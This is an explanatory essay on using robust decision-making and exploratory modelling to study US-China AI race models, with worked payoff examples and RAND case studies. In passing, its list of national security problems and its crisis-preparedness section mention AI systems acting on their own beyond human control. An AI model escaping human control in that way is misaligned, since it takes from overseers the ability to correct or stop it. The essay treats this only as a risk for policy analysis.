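# Robust decision-making and exploratory modelling for AI competition under deep uncertainty

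## Why one equilibrium is a weak basis for AI policy

Companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers often study this competition with a race model, a small mathematical model that specifies who the competitors are, what each can do (such as rush ahead or take time over safety), and what each receives for every combination of choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. They treat the equilibrium as a prediction of how the competitors will behave, and usually base policy advice on it. But the prediction depends on one set of assumptions, and nobody knows which set is right for AI.

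Robust decision making (RDM) is a procedure for choosing policies under deep uncertainty. Analysts run models over hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the sets under which a proposed policy fails, and change the policy until it does acceptably under most of the sets. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed RDM, and water agencies have used it for years, but its use in AI policy has barely begun.

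### Two reasonable assumptions, two different games

In an invented example, two states each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing also brings a chance of a disaster in which each state loses 20 points. For simplicity, that chance is the same whether one state races or both do. The table gives a state's average payoff for two values of that chance.

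| Own choice | Rival's choice | 5% chance of disaster | 15% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | Race | −1 | −3 |
| Race | Race | 1 | −1 |

At 5 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than −1 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. Each side would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back, so the agreement needs penalties heavy enough to make breaking it the worse choice.

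At 15 per cent, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 by also holding back and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since neither state wants to hold back alone. In this coordination game, each state needs good reason to expect restraint from the other. Inspections might provide that reason, but a crash programme started as a precaution could destroy the expectation.

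The switch comes at 10 per cent, and no measurement exists that could place the true chance on one side of that line.

Published models are similarly sensitive to their assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, played once, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition sharpens the rivalry, which is a little surprising for repeated play because textbooks usually present it as a route to cooperation. Only the last extension, which adds cumulative dangers such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), opens a possible way to cooperation.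 A government that relied on the first game alone would prepare for sabotage, but it might open talks if it considered the whole series.

Analysts also disagree about which basic game structure to start from. Abraham, Kavner and Moon called their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the familiar argument that "we" must build the technology because "they" will.

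### Deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers a million cars can estimate how many drivers will crash, even though it cannot tell which ones. This is ordinary risk, because the insurer knows the probabilities well enough to calculate with them. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. AI competition involves all three problems, since people disagree about which game the states are playing, how likely a disaster is, and whether a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster for both sides.

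Forecasts of the technology itself also show deep disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The median for full automation of labour was 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. Part of the spread comes from different definitions, and the wording of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation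 and using the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk. Another survey seems unlikely to resolve those differences.

The standard response to uncertainty is to put a probability on every possibility and choose the option with the best average result. In the example above, someone who gives equal weight to 5 per cent and 15 per cent arrives at 10 per cent, the point at which a state facing a restrained rival does equally well by racing or holding back. Averaging hides the fact that the better choice depends on which figure is right. Another analyst, with different weights and evidence just as good, would get a firm recommendation either to race or to hold back.

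### From prediction to stress test

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls the usual approach "predict, then act". Analysts assemble the best available forecast and recommend whatever works best if it comes true. This works when forecasts are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, the parties either argue over the forecast and never reach a decision, or settle on a plan that fails when events differ from the forecast.

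The alternative grew out of an argument at RAND, which in the early 1980s was putting a great deal of work into computer simulations of combat. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force set off on a two-month voyage, and RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces were involved and there was time to do the work, but the modellers declined, saying that their models existed to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

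In 1993, Steven Bankes divided computer models into two types. A consolidative model combines the known facts and, once it has passed its tests, can stand in for the real system. An exploratory model is used when such tests are impossible because data are missing or theories compete. Exploratory modelling means running models many times under a wide range of assumptions to learn what follows from each, without treating any one result as the forecast.

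For the invented race, this would mean varying the chance of disaster from 0 to 30 per cent and its cost from 5 to 50 points, and recording which game each combination produces. The result is a map with one border, where chance times cost equals 2. If a disaster costs 50 points, mutual restraint can hold at any chance above 4 per cent. If it costs 5, mutual restraint is unstable at every chance in the range. A minister can use the map, which makes no predictions, to see what she would have to believe for the advice to change, and people who disagree about the forecast can still discuss that.

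Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes built a decision procedure, robust decision-making (RDM), on this idea in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. RDM combines exploratory modelling, the contrasting futures of scenario planning, decision analysis's formal comparison of options, and a method RAND had developed for the US Army after the Cold War. In that method, planners search a written plan for assumptions that would make it fail if they proved false. A 2019 book, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, presented RDM alongside related methods, and the field now goes by that name, or DMDU.

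The procedure starts with decision-makers and analysts setting out what they want, what they could do and what they do not know. The analysts then run each candidate policy through the model in many futures, each a complete set of assumptions. Next, in a step called scenario discovery, they use statistical software to find simple conditions that distinguish the futures in which a policy fails. Finally, the participants either revise the policy to deal with those conditions or decide that the change is not worth making. If they revise it, they repeat the process with the new version. Lempert and colleagues describe this as running the analysis "backward", because the analysts start with a plan and then look for futures in which it would fail.

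RAND's analysis of American terrorism insurance shows how much a policy conclusion can depend on one assumption. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress offered a federal guarantee to bring them back. Congress had to decide by 2007 whether to renew the scheme, and the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both said renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied that payment from 0 to 100 per cent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other parameters, over thousands of runs. The payment and the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion mattered most. In these runs, the scheme saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both, and almost any payment other than zero would have reversed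 the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the scheme, and by RAND's own assessment its analysis played a significant part in the debate.

### A finished study: water in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. Its 2005 plan relied on a 75 per cent increase in groundwater use and a 600 per cent increase in recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND helped the agency test the plan in 2007.

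The analysts built a computer model of the region's water supply and ran the plan to 2030 in 200 futures, which differed in climate, in the price of imported water, and in how well the agency met its own targets. By the agency's standard, the plan failed if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. It failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. That 60 per cent is a share of the futures the analysts chose to run, not the plan's probability of failing, because nobody claimed to know how likely each future was.

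Scenario discovery then linked the plan's poor results to a combination of changes in three of the six uncertain parameters: rainfall at least 10 per cent lower, a drop of 3 per cent or more in the share of rain that seeps into the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imports than the agency expected. If any one of these did not occur, the plan did reasonably well.

The managers could therefore ask which repairs to make at once and which to leave until the danger appeared. The analysts compared fixed 25-year schedules with adaptive versions, in which the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it passed a set threshold. Adding only these checks and the responses they triggered, with the same near-term actions, cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Making every near-term improvement on the list would have removed nearly all the failures,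 but those measures were also the hardest to carry out. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which had 25 failures.

Most of the gain came from a promise to review the plan and respond, which is easy to write into a plan. It works for water because the agency can measure the gap and five years is soon enough to act on it. Neither condition is safe to assume in an AI race, where competitors hide their progress. The study's problem was also easier in one respect, since rainfall does not change in response to the plan.

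Other agencies adopted the method, and it has spread beyond water management. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's history in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

### How far this has reached AI

Searches of preprints and the open web up to October 2026 found no study that applies the full RDM loop to AI competition, which combines competing race models, many futures, an algorithmic search for failures and a revised policy. The searches were limited and would miss work inside governments or AI companies. They did find advocacy, some strategy papers that use similar reasoning, and one pilot with hand-made ratings.

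In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that official practice remains close to "predict, then act". Governments rank threats by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst of them. The British national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, which would exclude many of the novel dangers from AI. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country had prepared for roughly the right kind of disaster, but its plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19.

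A two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, makes the case for using DMDU on AI. The first article introduces the method. The second, *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), outlines an application that would simulate AI developers, regulators and the public as separate agents with their own rules of behaviour, use an algorithm to search for combinations of policies that balance several aims well, and test those combinations in tens of thousands of futures. Its candidate uncertainties include the number of secret AGI laboratories and the computing power AGI would need, and its candidate policies include licences, audits and tracking the supply of chips. The article reports no model runs, and when a reader asked in the comments for a worked example, the reply was that none existed and that earlier modelling of AI governance had mostly used game theory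 and conventional economics.

Three years later, in a June project proposal titled *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (2026) still reported seeing many AI scenarios and probability forecasts but no computational exploratory modelling. This is one person's knowledge of the field, though it agrees with what the searches found. Drescher proposes an open-source model that policy institutes could adapt, or a consultancy to adapt it for them, but warns that the idea could backfire. If many institutes build their plans on the same base model, they will all be unprepared at once for whatever it leaves out. It is also unclear whether they have staff to spare for the work.

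Lempert (2025), one of the method's founders, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that expert advice built on predictions can undermine trust when surprises are certain, and that experts should work with several models and with the people affected. The paper makes a general argument about policy analysis and does not test an AI policy.

RAND's newer work on AGI uses the reasoning of robust decision-making without the computation. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems having substantially automated more than half of AI research. (Language models did most of the drafting of that report, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.) In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,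 Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster first whatever course AGI takes, and keep its later options open. They are claiming that this strategy is robust, which a multi-model analysis could test.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues comes closest to an application. They collected scenarios for four classes of threat (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks), aiming to cover every combination of three yes-or-no features in each class, such as whether the harm was intended. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need in a crisis and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. Under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, mobilising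 institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share.

The researchers rightly treat this ranking as tentative, because no capability had more than two ratings and the ratings came from the team itself. The exercise also concerns a government's readiness for a crisis, so it includes no rival who might see the preparations and change course.

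## Framing the decision: who chooses, among what, and by what measure

An RDM analysis begins with four lists, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in their 2003 book under the letters XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors that affect the result but that the decision-maker can't control. L stands for policy levers, the actions the decision-maker could take. R stands for relationships, the models that connect actions and circumstances to results. M stands for measures of success, the criteria people would use to judge one outcome better than another.

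The formula m = R(x, l) connects the lists. Analysts pick a policy l and one set of values x for the uncertainties, and the model R gives m, a score on each measure. In the Southern California study, x included rainfall and the price of imported water, l was the agency's schedule of projects, R was the model of the region's supply, and the main measure was total cost.

The table fills in the lists for a US government choosing an AI strategy towards China.

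| List | Contents for a US strategy towards China |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | How far AI progress goes; how easily a rival can copy a breakthrough; what China is aiming for; how likely a rushed system is to cause a disaster |
| L: levers | Funding and permits; export controls; sabotage; agreements with China; safety rules; preparation for accidents and attacks |
| R: relationships | Race models with different players, moves and payoffs |
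| M: measures | Risk of catastrophe; relative power; economic benefit; risk of war |

The first three uncertainties come from Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on American strategy. AI might accelerate towards superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at almost everything) or level off. Rivals might copy breakthroughs quickly or struggle to catch up. China might be racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. With two possibilities for each uncertainty, there are eight possible worlds.

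Eight is a manageable number for a discussion, but some of the labels are too coarse for a model because they combine cases that an analyst would need to separate. For example, China might catch up easily by making its own advanced chips or by stealing models. American controls on chip exports would achieve almost nothing in the first case but would still delay China somewhat in the second.

China's aim also may not belong under X because, as the essay acknowledges, Beijing will decide how hard to race partly by watching Washington. Leaving China's behaviour in X assumes that Washington's choices don't affect it. Moving it into R and modelling how Beijing responds is harder but closer to the truth.

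Experts also disagree about R, so analysts who include only one proposed relationship are taking a side. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage take opposite views of how speed affects the risk of war. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when each state has to guess what the other has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

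### The candidate policies

Acceleration means building the most capable AI first, with public money, faster permits and light regulation. The consultancy American Global Strategies argues for this course in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. It quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Kreps also argues for speed, but for the sake of stability rather than victory.

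Export controls and limits on computing power aim to slow the rival. Training advanced AI takes many specialised chips, and the United States and its allies control much of the supply chain. Successive US administrations have used such controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the broader idea of keeping cutting-edge AI within a small group a "strategy of control", and notes that someone can consistently favour controls on chips and oppose them on software.

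In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by threatened sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state bids for AI dominance, its rivals can disable the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. This threat should deter any state from trying. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

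Coordinated pacing would let development continue at a speed that safety work can match. Its advocates include Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the signatories of the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The reasoning is that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone.

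A moratorium goes further and stops the most advanced work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international ban on developing superintelligence. They believe nobody knows how to control such a system, so it would make no difference who built it first.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy aims to let the United States survive a period in which China is ahead in the AI race, rather than to win the race or slow it. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple, so that rivals had less to gain from attacking it, and would build defences against their AI-enabled weapons.

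In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) presents resilience as a way to prepare for trouble too, but mainly for accidents and misuse at home. Jackson borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with little slack will have accidents whatever safety devices people add. If AI agents make such accidents routine, a country that limits the damage could overtake one that reached advanced AI sooner. Jackson wants individuals, firms and local governments to share the work, as they did in civil defence.

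*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) divides the field differently from these seven policies, into six archetypal strategies for the United States. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, Pascal posted a ChatGPT summary that lists the six as technological leadership, rapid adoption at home, dominance of global AI networks, domestic safety, shared benefits for Americans, and shared benefits for the world. If that list is right, several of the six are closer to goals than to levers, so two officials could both choose "domestic safety" and still disagree about export controls.

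Mazarr and Agachi also recommend several "no-regret" steps as a foundation for any fuller strategy. Climate planners use the term for measures that are worth their cost however the future turns out. That is a strong claim for any step in AI policy. Extra electricity generation, for example, looks useful in most of the eight worlds but would be a poor investment if AI progress stalled and demand fell. Analysts can use RDM to test the claim by adding a step to each strategy and looking for futures in which it makes the result worse.

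### Measures of success

Each of the four measures must be defined precisely enough for a model to calculate it. "Risk of catastrophe" could mean the chance that an AI-caused disaster kills more than a million people by 2040, or the chance of human extinction. The definition of "risk of war" must specify whether a covert attack on a data centre counts.

Relative power is harder to define. Jackson describes five overlapping races that other RAND researchers had distinguished: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global AI market, to use AI for military and intelligence purposes, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. A country could lead in one and trail in another. Using relative power as the measure also makes the model's game zero-sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. An agreement that makes both countries equally richer leaves their relative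 power unchanged, so a government that cared only about relative power would see little reason to cooperate.

Measured economic benefit depends on which costs the analyst subtracts and over how many years. Jackson measures net benefit, which is AI's benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, added up over time. Suppose one country gets advanced AI now and gains 10 units a year, but loses 6 of them to accidents. A more careful rival starts three years later, gains the same 10 and loses 2. After five years the early country leads 20 to 16. After six they are level at 24, and after ten the careful country leads 56 to 40. In this invented example, a study with a five-year horizon would recommend the wrong strategy to anyone who cared about the total after ten years.

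The usual way to handle several measures is to give each measure m a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate a single score, S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄. The next table shows this calculation for two policies in one future, again with invented scores. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| | Acceleration | Coordinated pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe | 30 | 70 |
| Relative power | 80 | 45 |
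| Economic benefit | 80 | 50 |
| Avoiding war | 40 | 65 |
| Total, equal weights | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Total, 40% on catastrophe and 20% on each of the rest | 52 | 60 |
| Total, 40% on relative power and 20% on each of the rest | 62 | 55 |

The policies tie under equal weights, although they differ by at least 25 points on every measure. The other two sets of weights each rank a different policy first, although the predictions are the same. Two officials who accept all eight scores can therefore still disagree about the policy because they value the results differently, and more research on AI would not resolve their disagreement. Kreps and Brundage, by contrast, disagree about how speed affects the risk of war, which evidence could in principle settle. A single total mixes these two kinds of disagreement, so RDM analysts usually report each measure separately.

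A weighted total also allows enough economic growth to offset any level of danger. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) rejects this for catastrophic and irreversible risks. She argues that these risks should limit which strategies are permissible, and that a nation should make trade-offs in its own favour only within that limit. If the table required a minimum score of 50 for avoiding catastrophe, acceleration would be ruled out whatever the weights, but a minimum of 25 would allow it. People would then argue about where to set the minimum, which would at least address their actual disagreement.

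### One policy, five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee based on a paper with Joel Predd, offers national security officials five problems as a rubric for judging defence strategy. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as some countries put it to better use than others. It might teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons. AI systems might act on their own, beyond human control. And the race to develop AGI might cause instability, if states misread each other and strike early.

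He has also warned that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June. For example, acceleration improves the chance that the United States gets a wonder weapon before China does, but it leaves less time to make sure AI systems stay under control and may convince Beijing that it has to act soon.

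Mitre points out that in past military revolutions, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it, so spreading AI quickly through the economy and the armed forces should help with the gradual shift in power. But if rapid adoption also puts powerful models in more hands, it makes the problem of nonexperts worse.

Threats of sabotage are aimed at the wonder weapon, and whether they work depends on what leaders believe. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could ever make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. If he is right, the wonder weapon is less dangerous than many people fear. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a state may attack anyway if it thinks its rival is close to having one. He also notes that the attacker can hide its role in a cyberattack or sabotage, which weakens any threat to retaliate.

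The rubric also leaves out economic benefit, because all five problems concern security. Under it, a policy that gave up a large part of AI's economic benefit for a slight gain in safety would look like a pure improvement. An analyst who used the five problems as the whole of M would therefore build a preference for caution into the analysis before running any model.

### How the frame can decide the answer

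Whose interests an analysis counts can affect its result more than any technical parameter. Cibralic describes a conflict between leaders' special duties to their own citizens and their duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a government that counts only American losses leaves out roughly 24 of every 25 deaths in a disaster that kills the same share of people in every country.

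In the invented race, each state lost 20 points in a disaster, and a state facing a restrained rival did better by holding back if the chance of disaster was above 10 per cent. If the United States counted the same loss per person for everyone in the world, and the gains from racing stayed the same, the loss would rise to about 500 points and the threshold would fall to about 0.4 per cent. Many people who think a disaster is unlikely would still put its chance above 0.4 per cent.

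Interests also differ within a country. Jackson explicitly leaves aside how benefits and costs fall on different groups. Net benefit as he measures it could be high even if the gains went to investors and the losses to workers.

The choice of players also matters. Abraham and colleagues model two countries and assume governments guide what their firms do. That simplifies the mathematics, but the US government does not own the leading American laboratories or decide what they build, and some laboratories would like to train their largest models abroad. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes a competition that includes actors other than states. In a model with only two states, American companies cannot race each other, so the analysis cannot show that domestic rules could slow part of the race without China's agreement.

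An assumption that looks harmless can also remove options from the analysis. In the basic version of Abraham and colleagues' game, each country chooses between a baseline and an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. A moratorium therefore cannot succeed in that game, whatever the payoffs. The model can still be useful for comparing speeds of development, but it cannot help decide whether to stop.

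The seven-policy menu also leaves out at least two possible candidates. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues for a national "marathon" to spread AI through the economy instead of a sprint to AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

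Governments can also combine policies. Seven levers that are each on or off give 128 combinations. Some make no sense, such as acceleration with a moratorium, but export controls with stronger defences at home might work better than either alone. The sensible combination may also change as AI develops. An analyst who scores seven separate policies, each fixed for twenty years, excludes both combinations and changes over time.

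## Assembling race models that differ in structure

An analyst can run a race model with ten thousand different parameter values and get the same answer every time. In a small model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, or U = m₁ − ψm₂, where ψ measures how much the rival's capability reduces that security. If safety work slows a country down, it lowers U at every value of ψ, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. Varying ψ cannot change that result because the formula has no term for a disaster.

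Changing the parameter values in a race model doesn't change its structure, which is who plays, what each player can do and see, who bears the risk and what winning brings. Different structures can give opposite answers to the same question, such as whether it is safer for competitors to know more about each other, and an analyst who uses only one model won't see the disagreement. In the oldest of the main race models, competitors who learn more about each other's capabilities usually take more risks, but in one of the newest, competitors who can hide their progress find it harder to hold back together.

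A multi-model ensemble runs each policy through several models, each over its own range of parameter values. To build one, analysts have to compare the models part by part to find where they differ. They then need a way to represent the same policy and measure the same outcomes in every model.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a model that many later modellers build on or dispute. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

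A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80 per cent of the time. A higher µ makes the race safer because capability then matters more than cutting safety.

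Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each team knows its own, and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind also cuts safety. When enmity and µ are both low, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

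In this model somebody always builds the AI. Nobody can stop or wait, and nobody can react to what a rival has just done.

### Two countries and one decision

The two-country game by Abraham and colleagues is simpler. Each country chooses a baseline programme or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If both make the same choice, their chances are equal. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the dangers of a rushed system.

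The table gives one country's expected payoff, first as a formula and then for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Formula | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

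Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 here, and lowers its payoff by c. If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 5, although both would get 6 if neither accelerated. If c is above 2.4, the game is a coordination game. At c = 3, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by holding back too and 5.4 by accelerating.

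Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Once its rival has accelerated, a country incurs c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too and improve its chance of coming first. This result depends on a second accelerating country adding nothing to the danger, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing. If the second country's acceleration added a loss of more than 2.4, a country would hold back even against a racing rival, which it would not do at any value of c in the original game.

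In the repeated version, the countries choose again in every round, and each round passes without AGI with probability p. Until AGI arrives, they earn interim returns from ordinary AI: C each if both hold back, D each if both accelerate, and, if only one accelerates, F for that country and E for its rival. If both countries must stick to their first choice, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

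Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI looks distant and ordinary AI pays well without haste.

Restraint can also hold when countries can react to each other. With c = 1 again, p = 0.9 and invented interim returns of C = 1, D = 0.8 and F = 1.2, the interim returns arrive nine times on average before AGI does. Mutual restraint is then worth 6 + 9 × 1 = 15 to each country, and accelerating alone throughout is worth 7.4 + 9 × 1.2 = 18.2, so restraint fails if the rival never responds. But if the rival responds by accelerating permanently, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, the country that accelerated first gets only 12.8, so restraint holds even though the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

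In the games by Root, by contrast, repetition sharpened the rivalry.

The two countries in the game by Abraham and colleagues are identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard in a race to superintelligence. Each can race or pause. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI specialists. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, so W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from losing control.

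If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Here Δ is the size of its lead and σ is technological uncertainty, which blurs the effect of the lead. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both choose alike. A country facing a rival that pauses will also pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

It will pause even against a racing rival if

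C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

These thresholds combine to produce four "worlds". The next table shows the values of C that lead to each one when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| World | What the countries do | C if the countries are level | C if the lead is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
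| Subversion | The laggard races and the frontrunner pauses | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The Leuven model usefully adds subversion. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a race with a single racer occurs only if holding back improves a country's chance of coming first, which they consider unlikely. In the Leuven model, a race with a single racer occurs at ordinary parameter values, because the frontrunner has enough of a lead to be cautious and the laggard has little to lose.

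Roussel and colleagues call the mutual pause a moratorium, but the name promises too much. When both countries pause in their model, one of them still wins, with no risk at all, so the "pause" is closer to slow and careful development. They also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, yet the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 1. There is no future in which nobody builds it. (The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

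The Leuven model is also closer to the model by Armstrong and colleagues than it looks. Only the ratio W/(1 + C) affects the countries' choices, and it plays the same role as enmity e in the earlier model. A game with W = 1 and C = 3 has the same equilibria as one with W = 0.5 and C = 1, since the ratio is 0.25 in both. An analyst who varied W and C separately would run many futures twice without noticing. The Leuven researchers' real changes were to limit countries to two levels of safety and to let luck help decide who wins.

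### Races that run on a clock

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each change their speed at any moment, choosing any value from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, where g is between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, both firms face the same hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The hazard can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold.

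A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β a year. If both keep level with the threshold, which the economists call pacing, their profits grow by only g(α − β) a year, but there is no hazard. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) a year to profit growth, at the risk of losing everything.

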